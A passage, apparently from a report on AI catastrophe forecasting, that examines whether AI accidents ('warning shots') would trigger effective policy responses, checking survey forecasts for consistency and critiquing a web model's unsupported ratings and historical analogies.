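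A disaster can therefore raise a forecaster's estimates of both the danger and the chance of a response. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed seven forecasters with strong track records. On average, the forecasters gave a 6% chance that by 2050 AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and that experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat.

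This 6% is the chance that the disaster happens and the response to it is poor. The chance of a poor response once the disaster has happened also depends on how likely the forecasters thought the disaster was. It would be 75% if they gave the disaster an 8% chance, but only 30% if they gave it a 20% chance.

Forecasts of this kind are also easy to get wrong. McCaslin and colleagues found that participants often gave contradictory answers. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of a major accident at 20% cannot put the chance of catastrophe after such an accident above 5%, because 20% × 5% accounts for all of the 1%. Forecasters should check for such contradictions before using any estimate that depends on an accident.

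One AI forecaster published a quick calculation much like the one in the table, assuming the world was heading for catastrophe unless a warning shot changed its course. The forecaster gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to get it adopted, and a 5% chance that the plan would then prevent the catastrophe. The product is about 0.7%. Replacing the 5% with 30%, the middle value for a rule that covers the dangerous activity, gives 4%. Most of the difference from the table's results therefore comes from the estimate of whether the plan would work, which no historical record can settle.

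Some published numbers are assumptions that could be mistaken for evidence. The *Societal Response & Adaptation Model*, a web page about how society might adapt to AI, rates the response of institutions at 0.15 with no warning shot, 0.30 after minor incidents and 0.60 after a major accident. It gives no data or method for these ratings and doesn't define the scale, so a forecaster can't treat 0.60 as a 60% chance of a law. The ratings also rise steeply with the size of the accident, while in the coal record the chance of a law rose only slightly with the number of deaths.

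The page compares AI with five past events, including Three Mile Island and the 2008 financial crisis. It lists a response to every one, so the comparison can't show how often governments fail to respond. It gives the response time for the financial crisis as 3 to 12 months and lists the Dodd-Frank Act as a result, but Congress passed that act 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

The page also gives a 60% chance that a warning shot comes before a catastrophe, a 35% chance that institutions can respond in time and a 45% chance that public concern leads to effective action. Their product is about 9%, close to the table's middle estimate for fifteen years. The agreement does not independently support either number, because the page does not derive the three probabilities from past cases and two of them partly measure the same thing.
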